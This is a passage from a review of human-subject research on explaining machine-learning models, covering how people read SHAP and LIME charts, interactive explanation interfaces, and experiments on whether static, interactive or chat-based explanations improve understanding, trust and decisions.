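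Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, who again used either SHAP or a GAM. They provided a tutorial and asked participants to describe the axes of each chart in their own words. For charts of a single prediction, 5.6 per cent accurately described what the score axis represented, and another 16.4 per cent got it partly right. About 23 per cent just repeated the axis title. Most of the rest misunderstood it, often taking the scores for the model's predictions. Typed answers may understate what people know, but even counting the partly right answers, fewer than a quarter could explain the scores.

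People can find the longest bar without knowing what its length measures, which helps explain the contrast with the 87 per cent in the house-price experiment. Not knowing what the length measures matters only when someone has to use the answer, for example to decide whether a jump at 38 is a discovery or a fault in the data.

Participants who used the GAM read its charts more accurately and with less mental effort than SHAP users read theirs. Kaur and colleagues take this as a sign that GAM-based explanations are easier to understand. But the two groups also saw different displays. SHAP's chart for single predictions was the force plot, and one data scientist in the earlier sessions had complained of needing calipers to measure it. Some of the GAM's advantage may come from its charts.

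The survey showed that people can score well on questions about a chart that is completely wrong. About half of the participants saw charts on which Kaur and colleagues had rearranged the feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants answered questions about the charts as accurately as those who saw the real ones, and were as confident that they understood them. They had less confidence in the model, but they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicion about it or significantly less willing to deploy it.

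In this survey, people who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study using data on the Titanic's passengers, found no advantage from experience. Eleven novices answered 80.9 per cent of the questions correctly and 12 experts 74.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small.

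The two groups used SHAP differently, though. Novices studied the plots closely and preferred bar charts, but many treated SHAP as the truth about the data. One misremembered a plot as showing that men had been more likely to survive than women, then used this to confirm another prediction. Experts preferred denser charts and complained that they couldn't see how SHAP had calculated the values. One wondered whether a value of −0.86 was a slope. It isn't, but that was the right question to ask, and a better-looking chart wouldn't answer it. Several experts also blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model. Naqvi and colleagues conclude that novices rely on the tool too much and experts too little, so a single default chart is unlikely to correct both problems.

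### Charts designed together

Researchers from the two fields might produce better charts if they worked together from the start. Cunha (2025) tried this in *Producing and Evaluating Visual Representations Toward Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at PUC-Rio, a university in Rio de Janeiro, after a discouraging pilot study. In the pilot, 11 people with mathematical or statistical training classified patients from a diabetes dataset, disguised as records of an extraterrestrial disease so that medical knowledge wouldn't help. Those who used waterfall plots were more confident than those who used bar charts or beeswarm plots (which show every case as a dot), but 25 per cent of their answers were correct, the lowest share of the three groups. Only three or four people used each chart, so this result is little more than a warning to test further.

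For the main study, Cunha explained SHAP to three visualisation researchers. Each of them sketched charts alone, and then all three met to criticise the sketches and combine them. They ended up with a set of four:

- a bar chart of the SHAP values
- histograms showing where the case's feature values fell among the training data
- distributions showing for which feature values the model had been right or wrong, with the spread of SHAP values alongside
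- a grid showing which ranges of feature values went with which SHAP values

Fifteen people then tried to predict the decisions of a model that approves or rejects loans. Each person judged four applicants from the applicants' details alone and another four from the new charts. They got 14 of 60 answers right without the charts and 17 of 60 with them, which is not a significant difference. Random guessing would have given about 30. Something about the cases or the scoring must have worked against the participants, so the result is weak evidence about the charts either way. The task also suits SHAP badly because a complete SHAP chart includes the model's prediction, so asking readers to guess it means hiding part of the explanation.

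Participants nevertheless preferred the new set to SHAP's own charts for single predictions. On each of five qualities, including usefulness and trustworthiness, eight or nine people chose the new set and three or four chose SHAP's. But three of the 15 participants had designed the new set. If they all voted for their own work, the lead among the others shrinks to as little as five against four. The new set also contained more information, such as where the model tends to make mistakes, so people may have preferred it more for that information than for its visual design. Adding the information would still be a contribution, since SHAP's attributions contain nothing about the model's mistakes, and readers could use it to decide whether to trust a prediction.

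Many participants found the new charts hard to interpret, and most said they wanted text as well. Text might help, but it complicates comparisons between methods. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, in a tool for estimating cancer risk, and also compared charts with text. Occlusion-1 had no clear advantage, and any apparent advantage may have been due to the text format. A team that tests each method in only one format could easily credit the algorithm with a success that came from the display.

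### Choosing a chart to fit a claim

The best chart may also depend on what the reader is trying to find out. Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations*, start from a conclusion that the reader has already drawn and work back to a chart that can confirm or refute it. Their prototype works in four steps:

1. The reader looks at a SHAP chart and types in what it seems to show.
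2. A language model classifies the statement as a single reading, a comparison between features, or a correlation, and rewrites it in a standard form.
3. If the statement is too vague to test, the reader fills in what is missing.
4. The software highlights the relevant parts of the original chart and, if another type of chart would suit the claim better, draws that as well.

In one example, someone looks at a scatter plot from a model of diabetes and writes that blood pressure contributes to the disease's progression in most patients. Because the dots overlap, it is hard to judge how many patients the claim applies to. The prototype therefore draws two swarms of dots side by side, one for patients whose blood pressure raised the prediction and one for patients whose blood pressure lowered it. The second swarm is larger, so the claim is false.

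This is a sensible use of expertise in visualisation, because it involves judging which charts work best for each task. The evidence is still thin. Of 25 people recruited online, 84 per cent called the added charts and highlighting "very helpful". When participants had missed a false statement, they noticed the error 56 per cent of the time after seeing the new display. There was no control group, so some of them might have noticed it just by looking at the old display again. In three further interviews, people said they couldn't always see how a new chart related to what they had written.

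The prototype also checks statements only against the SHAP values. It can check whether blood pressure has a negative attribution for most patients, but not whether SHAP has filled in the missing features sensibly or whether lowering a patient's blood pressure would change the prediction.

### When a readable chart still misleads

Collaris and colleagues say they assumed SHAP's numbers were accurate and treated understanding the attributions as a stand-in for understanding the model. In the garden and shed example, interventional SHAP gave the shed 0 and conditional SHAP gave it 25. A reader could answer every question about either bar chart correctly without learning that the other exists.

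People may read SHAP's charts well without making better decisions. Collaris and colleagues suggest that the charts could help a buyer decide how much to bid for a house, but nobody in their experiments had to make a bid.

Trust is easier to measure than understanding, but the two can move in opposite directions. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) compared six displays, including SHAP's waterfall and force plots and LIME's bars, in studies with 818 non-experts. It also varied design features, such as whether the contributions appeared as explicit numbers. Explicit numbers helped people understand a biased model and notice its bias. A good explanation should lower trust in such a model, and the better people understood the model, the less they trusted it.

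But Kaufman and colleagues also raised trust through design alone. When the design made the bias less noticeable, people trusted the model more, although it was just as unfair as before and they understood its individual decisions about as well. The effect was small, at 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 for making the model fairer. That design would probably have scored well on a quiz about importance, direction and additivity.

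## What can an interactive interface add to LIME and SHAP?

A static chart shows one set of attributions from one method with one choice of settings. Many of the problems with LIME and SHAP involve information that such a chart leaves out, such as the result at another kernel width or the model's prediction for a slightly different case. An interactive interface lets readers try these alternatives. Visualisation researchers have built many such systems, but they often evaluate them with case studies, in which a few people apply the system to a realistic problem without comparing it with anything else.

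### Changing the method's settings

*ExplainExplore* (Collaris and van Wijk, 2020) presents a system that lets data scientists choose the settings of a LIME-like explanation. The user picks a case, decides how to alter copies of it, and chooses a surrogate, such as a linear model or a shallow decision tree. The software then refits the surrogate and redraws the attributions. It also shows how well the surrogate fits, which LIME's standard chart leaves out, as well as similar cases and the effect of small changes to the chosen case.

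In an example from Eindhoven University of Technology, a model predicts that someone has a 28 per cent chance of diabetes, and skin thickness, blood glucose and body mass index have the largest attributions. A panel beside them shows whether skin thickness would still matter if the skin were slightly thicker or thinner. If its importance vanished after such a small change, the reader would have reason to doubt its large attribution.

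Collaris, Pechenizkiy and van Wijk (2024), in *RATE-Analytics*, report a use case with data scientists who manage debtors at Achmea, a Dutch insurer. The data scientists used the explanations to find faults in a model, identify possible improvements, and support their everyday decisions. Because they do this work for a living, the result is more relevant than those of most quizzes. But no similar group worked with LIME's standard chart, so we can't tell from the use case how much the interaction contributed.

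Displaying the fit is a real gain, as Lundberg and Lee's invented sickness score illustrates. The score is 5 for a patient with either symptom, 2 with both and 0 with neither. If each missing symptom multiplies a copy's weight by $t$, LIME gives a patient with both symptoms these attributions, and the surrogate has this weighted $R^2$:

| $t$ | Attribution of each symptom | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
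| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −1.4 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | −2.9 | 0.96 |

A user can get any attribution between −3 and 1 by changing the kernel width. The standard chart would show two solid bars of length 1 for the top row, although the surrogate's $R^2$ is 0.11, which means it reproduces very little of the model's behaviour.

A good fit doesn't show that the kernel width is right, though. The fit approaches 1 as the kernel narrows because the copy with neither symptom loses nearly all its weight, so the surrogate hardly has to match it. The bottom row suits someone asking what would happen if one symptom went away, since the score would rise by 3. Someone comparing the patient with a healthy person needs a different answer, such as SHAP's 1 and 1, which add up to the difference between their scores.

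Collaris, Pechenizkiy and van Wijk argue that many explanations can be equally valid and useful by the usual tests, so they let data scientists choose among them using their knowledge of the field. ExplainExplore is designed to find explanations that "fit the subjective preference of data scientists". That is reasonable if the preference is about which question to ask, but risky if it is for a particular answer, and data scientists can use the same slider to pursue either.

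The risk is easier to see in a medical system. *ExpLIMEable*, by Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues, lets users vary LIME's explanations of a neural network for detecting three kinds of tumour in brain scans. LIME needs each scan divided into patches. The user chooses one of four algorithms to divide it and adjusts the algorithm's settings with sliders, and the software then recomputes the explanation.

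Users can also add a step that standard LIME lacks. The software arranges the altered scans on a map by similarity, groups them, and fits the surrogate only to those in the original scan's group. This changes the sampling, so ExpLIMEable is partly a new algorithm as well as an interface to LIME.

Users can browse 36 precomputed explanations for each of six prepared scans, arranged in rows that each vary one setting. A scatter plot gives an overview of 500 combinations of settings, and an arrow traces the user's path between them.

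Laguna and colleagues describe two imagined user sessions. In one, the user notices a cluster of explanations with very large patches, in which most of the brain seems to count as evidence of a tumour. After trying other ways of dividing the scan, the user tentatively concludes that LIME is more robust when one large patch contains the whole tumour. Laguna and colleagues ran no user study and did not measure whether the new step made LIME more robust.

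A single default picture would have hidden this sensitivity. But a user has to know where the tumour is to draw a patch around it, and the resulting explanation can't show whether the network relies on the whole tumour or only on its edge.

They hope that clinicians will eventually select settings that give "a faithful explanation aligned with their mental model". Faithfulness and alignment conflict whenever the model works in a way the clinician doesn't expect. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves and huskies, LIME was useful because it highlighted the snow. Someone who expected to see ears and snouts, and adjusted the patches until LIME highlighted those, would have missed the fault. With 500 combinations of settings to choose from, a determined user may well find an explanation that looks right.

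### Comparing methods

People also choose between explanations when they run more than one method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought it pointless to compare the sizes of the attributions, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values measure different things. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

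Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four of them compare the top $k$ features of two explanations:

- *Feature agreement* is the share of the top features that appear on both lists.
- *Rank agreement* counts only shared features in the same position.
- *Sign agreement* counts only shared features with the same direction.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same direction.

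For explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ with top features $T_k(E_a)$ and $T_k(E_b)$, for instance,

$$\text{sign agreement}=\frac{\bigl|\{s\in T_k(E_a)\cap T_k(E_b):\operatorname{sign}(E_a,s)=\operatorname{sign}(E_b,s)\}\bigr|}{k}$$

The other two measures apply to any features the user cares about, such as salary and credit score. *Rank correlation* compares the overall order of these features in the two explanations, and *pairwise rank agreement* is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

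The team compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on a model's gradients. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for at least some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on credit data with 20 features, and even more on news text, where most pairs agreed on the position and direction of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. But on photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

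The measures need a baseline to be meaningful. On the COMPAS data, the team compared the top five of seven features, so any two lists must share at least three. Lists drawn at random would have an average feature agreement of 0.71, so a high score on this data is weak evidence that the explanations agree beyond chance.

The methods disagreed mainly because they computed different quantities, so more computing power would not have removed much of the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, and for the COMPAS data they used every subset of features, which makes Kernel SHAP exact.

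In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies each saw five pairs of bar charts and said which explanation they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it. About a third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better, which suggests that people favour the answer they expected even without a slider.

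Krishna and colleagues also report that, of the 14 participants who said they met disagreements between explanations at work, seven used personal rules of thumb to resolve them and five had no method (together 86 per cent). The other two suggested measuring faithfulness.

Algorithm designers have tried to remove the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it, with an adjustable setting for the amount of disagreement. Some models make agreement easier. If the house-price formula had no interaction term, LIME would give the garden 50 and the station 30 at any kernel width, and SHAP would give the same values with a baseline house that has neither. But retraining doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use, and methods that agree can still all be wrong.

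In *Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko (2026) leave the model unchanged and show the disagreement on screen. Their model is a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. It classifies stretches of a fishing vessel's track as forward movement, trawling, port entry or exit, or anchoring, with 97 per cent accuracy. The software extracts 9,515 if-then rules from the trees and calculates attributions with Tree SHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME.

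Each attribution method gets its own grid, with a row for every feature and ten columns for ranges of its values. Red cells mark values that push the forest's prediction towards a class, and blue cells mark values that push it away. The square inside each cell is larger when more rules use that range. Users can swap methods, change the number of columns, and look for places where the colours and squares conflict.

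All the methods treated high speeds as evidence of forward movement, but their results differed on curvature. Tree SHAP treated low curvature as evidence against forward movement, while Kernel SHAP, LIME and the rules treated it as evidence in favour. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues favoured the majority result because a vessel moving forward in a straight line should have low curvature. They suggest that Tree SHAP may have captured a complex interaction.

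The display revealed the conflict, but this is a weak way to settle it. Kernel SHAP should reach the same answer as Tree SHAP if it has enough samples and both methods fill in missing features in the same way, so a contradiction between them is a reason to check those two conditions. The majority's agreement is weak evidence because Kernel SHAP and LIME often alter each feature independently of the others and can make the same mistake. The argument about straight lines concerns ships, but the forest may have learned something strange about curvature, and people use explanations partly to find that out.

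Kathirgamanathan and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to a method, or excluding it, if it systematically contradicts both the other methods and expert knowledge. Doing so could remove the only explanation that exposes a fault. They found that methods agreed more on large attributions and concluded that these are more trustworthy. Part of this agreement is arithmetic, because a small difference can reverse the sign of a small attribution but not of a large one. The system's designers evaluated it in a case study and did not test it with other users.

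*Mountaineer* compares explanation methods more abstractly. It turns each method's attributions into a graph and links the graph to the data and the model's predictions. The graphs give explanations with different scales a common form, but users still have to decide which explanation to believe.

### Changing the case

A more direct way to test the curvature dispute is to lower the curvature of some real tracks and run the forest again. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) describes Prospector, a system for data scientists that is built around such experiments and doesn't need LIME or SHAP. Each feature of a patient has a horizontal bar with a movable marker at the patient's value. When the user drags the marker, the software runs the model on the altered patient and updates the predicted risk. The bar's background colour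 shows the predicted risk at other values, and the marker snaps back from values known to be impossible.

When a user removes only the garden from the house with a garden and a station, the price falls by 90, from 320 to 230. Removing only the station lowers it by 70, to 250. Removing both lowers it by 120, which is 40 less than the two separate drops combined, so the user can see that the features interact. SHAP's bars of 70 and 50 don't show this interaction. Dragging a marker also shows what would happen if a feature increased, which most participants in Collaris and colleagues' chart experiment wrongly tried to read from SHAP's bars.

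Prospector summarises a model's general behaviour with *partial dependence*. For a feature $f$ and a value $v$, the software sets the feature to $v$ in all $N$ cases, leaves everything else unchanged, and averages the predictions:

$$\text{PD}_f(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{pred}(x_i)\quad\text{with } x_{i,f}=v$$

If all four kinds of house are equally common, the partial dependence is 285 with a garden and 215 without.

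Krause and colleagues used such a curve to find a fault in a medical model. They expected risk to rise with blood glucose, but the curve dipped at the average value. A histogram underneath showed that most patients had exactly that value, because someone had filled in missing measurements with the average. The model had partly learned to recognise patients without a glucose test. The fault resembles the one that Kaur and colleagues planted at age 38, which few of their data scientists questioned. Putting the histogram under the curve probably makes such faults easier to spot, though nobody has compared the two displays.

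*Interacting with Predictions* (Krause, Perer and Ng, 2016) evaluated Prospector in a case study with a team of data scientists who were improving models that detect the onset of diabetes from medical records. As with ExplainExplore, the case study is evidence that professionals can use the system, but it did not measure how they would have done without it. Google's What-If Tool later brought similar experiments on individual cases to a wider audience.

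Dragging a marker can create impossible combinations of values, as LIME's sampling can, and greying out impossible values of one feature doesn't prevent this. Users may also assume that a change that alters the prediction would alter the real outcome. For example, lowering the glucose marker may reduce the predicted risk even if a drug that lowers glucose wouldn't reduce the patient's actual risk.

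### Steering the computation

Partial dependence requires many more predictions when it has to show how features interact. With 20 features, ten values for each and 1,000 cases, the single-feature curves take 200,000 predictions. The 190 pairs of features, with 100 combinations of values each, take 19 million, and the 1,140 groups of three take more than a billion. Even if a computer could make all these predictions, nobody could examine a chart for every group of three.

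Angelini and colleagues (2023) let the analyst steer this work. Their software displays rough results that become more accurate as it runs, and the analyst chooses which features and ranges of values it examines next. They illustrated the approach with a case study. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues cite this system in their survey as their example of improving a popular method through its interface, but interface design is hard to separate from algorithm design here, because the analyst's choices determine which quantities the computer estimates and how precisely.

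The same idea would suit LIME and SHAP. BayesLIME can already estimate how many more copies it needs to narrow the range around an attribution. A user could click on a bar whose range includes zero and ask for more precision there, without waiting for every other explanation to improve. This wouldn't tune the result towards a preferred answer, because more copies of the same kind shrink the error without changing what LIME is estimating. Steering is riskier when it determines where to look, because an analyst who examines only the interactions that seem plausible will miss the others.

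Interfaces can also create a need for better algorithms. StrategyAtlas, a later system from the ExplainExplore project, maps every case in a dataset by its attributions, which takes a lot of computing. Collaris, Pechenizkiy and van Wijk say that LEMON made these maps much faster to produce.

### From one case to the whole model

A SHAP chart for one loan application doesn't show whether its bars are typical. Chromik's SHAPRap, described in *Making SHAP Rap*, puts the single case beside a summary of many others. One view is a spreadsheet of loan applications, with cells coloured red or green according to how far each entry raises or lowers the predicted risk of default. The other has a box plot for every feature value, showing the range of its SHAP values across the data. Pointing at a cell or box shows a written explanation. The software doesn't recalculate any attributions as the user explores,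 so the benefit has to come from the context these views provide.

In the earlier example, where the four kinds of house are equally common in the background data, a garden has a SHAP value of 40 in a house near a station and 30 in one farther away. A box plot for "garden" would stretch from 30 to 40, and its width would show that the garden's contribution depends on something else. SHAPRap marks a contribution as very unusual if it lies more than one and a half box lengths beyond the box, and warns users against generalising from it.

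Chromik tested the prototype on 16 graduates, of whom six knew how to read a box plot and four had practical experience of machine learning. After exploring it for 10 to 15 minutes, they used the box plots to predict the model's output for six applications. Six participants did worse than random guessing would on average. Eleven said they understood at least which features mattered more than others, but only six of them beat random guessing. One participant understood the boxes but "found it hard to actually apply this data to the applicants".

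The test also somewhat favoured the interface, because Chromik chose applications with at most two unusual contributions, for which a summary of typical behaviour should work best. Several participants praised the written explanations, and some were overwhelmed by the interactions between features. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of the text, the box plots and the interactivity. Chromik presents it as a formative evaluation, meant to guide further design, and it suggests that context needs more explanation than a short introduction can provide.

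A simpler link between the two levels has done better. Collaris, Pechenizkiy and van Wijk describe the Contribution-Value plot, which shows how a feature's attribution changes with its value across all cases. In an online survey of 22 specialists in machine learning and visualisation, people were more accurate, more confident and faster with the plot than with earlier techniques. However, unlike most of Chromik's participants, they were experts.

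### Keeping a record of the search

In practice, people combine these steps. An engineer might notice an odd attribution, compare methods, alter the case to see which explanation fits, and correct the training data. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, argue that asking which explanation method is best is the wrong question, because a single method gives only one perspective and is easy to misunderstand on its own.

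The explAIner framework, which inspired the design of ExpLIMEable, divides the work into understanding a model, diagnosing its faults and refining it. It offers explanation methods for different kinds of user and records their steps so that they can return to them or report them to others. Nine people of varying expertise tried it and gave their impressions, which are better evidence of whether the workflow seems sensible than of whether it leads to correct conclusions.

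The record matters because every extra option gives users another chance to find the answer they want, a risk that Chatzimparmpas considers inherent in any use of expert knowledge. The proposed remedy is to display the history of the analysis and its uncertainty, and to mark clearly where an explanation departs from the model. A colleague could then see that someone had tried 40 kernel widths and kept the only one that made fever look harmful. This would discourage selective reporting, but only if colleagues checked the history, and it wouldn't show which width was appropriate.

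A stricter safeguard would be to choose the settings on one group of cases and apply them unchanged to new ones. In ExpLIMEable's second imagined session, the user does something close to this by uploading new scans to see whether earlier findings still hold. Designers could also test for the problem by giving people a model with a known fault, such as reliance on snow, and letting them adjust the explanation freely. If people using the sliders miss the fault more often than people who see only LIME's default picture, the added control has made the explanation less trustworthy, even if users prefer it.

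## Do people judge better with interactive explanations?

Researchers have evaluated most interactive systems only with case studies, but several teams have run experiments comparing people who got an interactive explanation with people who got a static one or none. Some experiments measured understanding or trust, and others measured accuracy or appropriate reliance. People often improved on one of these measures but not on the others.

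### Working out how a model behaves

The clearest success for interaction comes from *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The researchers recruited 202 people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and analysed the answers of the 199 who passed an attention check. Participants had to work out how an algorithm made admissions decisions for a master's programme. The algorithm was a linear model that used 15 attributes, such as test scores, to sort applicants into four groups from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

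People using the static interface scrolled through a fixed set of applicants and saw the decision on each. Those using the interactive one could change an applicant's attributes and watch the decision update. Each interface also had a "white-box" version, in which a bar showed how the weighted attributes added up to the decision, much as SHAP's charts do. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

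The quiz had 12 questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. In three of them, Cheng and colleagues hid the attribute's name so that people couldn't fall back on common sense, as many probably did with crime rates in the house-price experiment on SHAP's charts. Their regressions imply these averages:

| Interface | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
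| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Static | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Static, white-box | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, white-box | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues report that people using interactive explanations answered 2.06 more questions correctly than those using static ones and took 4.75 minutes longer. Those figures seem to count the control group as part of the static group. Comparing each interactive interface with its static counterpart gives a smaller but still substantial gain of 1.5 to 1.8 questions, with a little over four minutes of extra time.

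It is less clear what people had learned. The recorded time includes using the interface to answer the quiz, so people with the interactive version could probably enter an applicant from a question and read off the answer. That is useful, but it makes their scores weaker evidence that they had learned how the model works. They also spent longer on the task, and the static groups might have scored somewhat better with the same amount of time.

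Trust in the algorithm was about the same in all five groups. Some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making such decisions, no matter how well it worked. Participants did not decide on any applications themselves, so the experiment did not measure how accurate their decisions would be or how much they would rely on the algorithm.

The white-box bar raised people's scores without raising their ratings of how well they understood the algorithm. More often, people make the opposite error and overestimate their understanding, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth". In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied people without technical training who read additive explanations of single predictions, the kind that SHAP produces. Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell once they had to test it.

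### Making decisions with a model's help

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, had people make the decisions themselves in three tasks, recruiting 1,296 Mechanical Turk workers for each. In the first task, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

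Participants practised on a few examples and then judged 20 cases, half of which resembled the model's training data. The model for defendants was trained only on people in their mid-twenties or older, and the unfamiliar defendants were younger. The static explanation used colour to show which features or words pushed the prediction each way. The interactive one added the model's coefficients and let people change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, to see whether the prediction changed. Some groups had help only during practice, and one had none.

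Interaction made no significant difference to accuracy in any of the tasks, for familiar or unfamiliar cases. It also did not make people less likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. Liu and colleagues chose a sample size that gave them a 95 per cent chance of detecting even a small effect, so this null result deserves more weight than most.

The biography task suggests that the experiment could detect useful help. On familiar cases, people did significantly better when they saw the model's predictions and explanations while deciding, but the static version worked about as well as the interactive one. The crime tasks left less room for improvement. For familiar defendants awaiting trial, people without help were right 60.9 per cent of the time and the model 68.4 per cent. For younger defendants, the figures were 55.9 and 55.0 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin.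 Even a perfect explanation of such a model can be of little use for predicting what a defendant will do.

Even so, participants in both crime tasks found the model's help more useful when the explanations were interactive. In the pretrial task, people who had used the interactive version were also more likely to name age and type of offence as important to their own decisions, and less likely to name previous convictions. In the reoffending task, they were more likely to name race and sex.

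Liu and colleagues suggest that interaction may reinforce people's biases. The evidence for this is mixed, because they judged a feature's importance by its correlation with what defendants actually did, and race ranks among the top three features in the reoffending data by that measure. Participants who changed a defendant's race and saw the prediction change may have learned something true about the model, which would be a good reason to question the model rather than copy it.

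### Asking questions in conversation

With a chat interface, people can ask a question without having to know, as dashboard users do, which control or explanation method will answer it. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a system that interprets a typed question, computes the explanation it calls for and replies in words. Of the healthcare workers who tried it on a model that predicts disease, 73 per cent agreed that they would use it over existing systems. Among machine-learning professionals, 85 per cent agreed that it was easier to use. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) reports that free-form conversation about static explanations improved people's comprehension, acceptance and trust.

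He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested whether chat also improves decisions. Their 306 participants, from the recruitment website Prolific, each judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. There were five groups:

- The control group got the advice without an explanation.
- The dashboard group could also open five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, partial dependence, and a tool for changing the applicant's details.
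- The menu-chat group got the same explanations from a chatbot by choosing from set questions.
- The evaluative-chat group had the same menus, plus prompts that compared the explanations with the features they had said they relied on.
- The GPT-4 group could type any question to an assistant built on that language model.

He and colleagues measured appropriate reliance with two ratios, which cover the cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice:

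$$\text{corrections accepted}=\frac{\text{wrong first answers changed after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{right answers kept}=\frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

| Group | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Corrections accepted | Right answers kept | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
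| Control | 62% | 74% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 |
| Menu chat | 67% | 89% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 |
| Evaluative chat | 64% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 89% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 |

Every interface made people agree with the AI more and made them significantly worse at keeping a right answer when the advice was wrong. Only the menu-chat group was significantly better than the control group at accepting corrections.

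Suppose someone ignores the explanations and, whenever the AI disagrees, switches to its answer with a fixed probability $p$. On average, they will accept a share $p$ of the corrections and keep a share $1-p$ of their right answers, so the two ratios will add up to 1. In the experiment, the ratios add up to 0.92 for the control group, 0.79 for the dashboard and 0.59 for GPT-4. These totals are rough because the AI was wrong about only three of the ten applications, so the second ratio is based on very few cases per person. But the totals give no sign that the explanations taught people when to disagree.

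The AI in this study was right 70 per cent of the time, so someone who always followed it would have been more accurate than the average of every group. Agreeing with it more often could therefore have raised accuracy, though the differences between the groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.059). If an AI were less accurate than its users, the same deference would lower their accuracy.

He and colleagues found no significant advantage for chat over the dashboard in their tests, although their abstract says chat can bring about a better understanding of the AI. Their one objective measure compared the three features each participant named with SHAP's ranking, and the GPT-4 group scored significantly worse on it than the other three groups given explanations. But participants named the features that had influenced their own decisions, so someone who understood the model and disagreed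 with it would also have scored badly. People with the dashboard or the menus rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than the control group did, with no significant difference between dashboard and chat.

He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might give better explanations, but they worry that more fluent answers would only make the AI more persuasive.

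A more recent experiment also found no advantage for a language model. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained a model on too little data so that people had mistakes to find. It predicted hourly bicycle rentals by adding up a separate curve for each feature. The lack of data made some curves implausible. One, for example, predicted more rentals in high winds. The 42 participants worked in fields such as marketing, operations and consulting. All saw the curves and could get further help either from an assistant built on an OpenAI language model or from a fixed list of questions and answers.

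They practised on 16 cases, with feedback on the true number of rentals, and then made predictions on new cases without feedback or help. On average they were off by 99 bicycles, against 121 for the model. They had clearly learned to correct some of its errors, but the type of help seemed to make little difference:

| Measure | Language-model assistant | Fixed questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
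| Average prediction error, in bicycles | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Questions on how the model works | 50% correct | 47% correct |
| Questions on where it goes wrong | 34% correct | 31% correct |

Kruschel and colleagues are too confident in expecting a larger sample to change their result little, because their results are preliminary and come from 42 people. Based on their test statistics, the assistant could plausibly reduce the average error by about 10 bicycles or increase it by about 15. Either would matter, given that participants beat the model by 21. The experiment also had no group without help, so the improvement on the model may have come entirely from the feedback. Participants didn't use the assistant much, although they spent an average of 74 minutes on the study.

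### What people like and what it costs them

The practitioners interviewed for *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) were enthusiastic about explanations they could question in ordinary language. Of 26 respondents, 24 also said it was important for explanations to come with reliable measures of their accuracy. One complained, "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!" A chat interface doesn't meet that need unless someone has also measured the explanation's faithfulness, which is a job for algorithm designers.

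Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an explanation works. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested the effect of adding text written by a language model to seven kinds of explanation, including LIME and SHAP charts. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26. Trust seemed to rise because people felt they understood more, which is worrying if they were mistaken.

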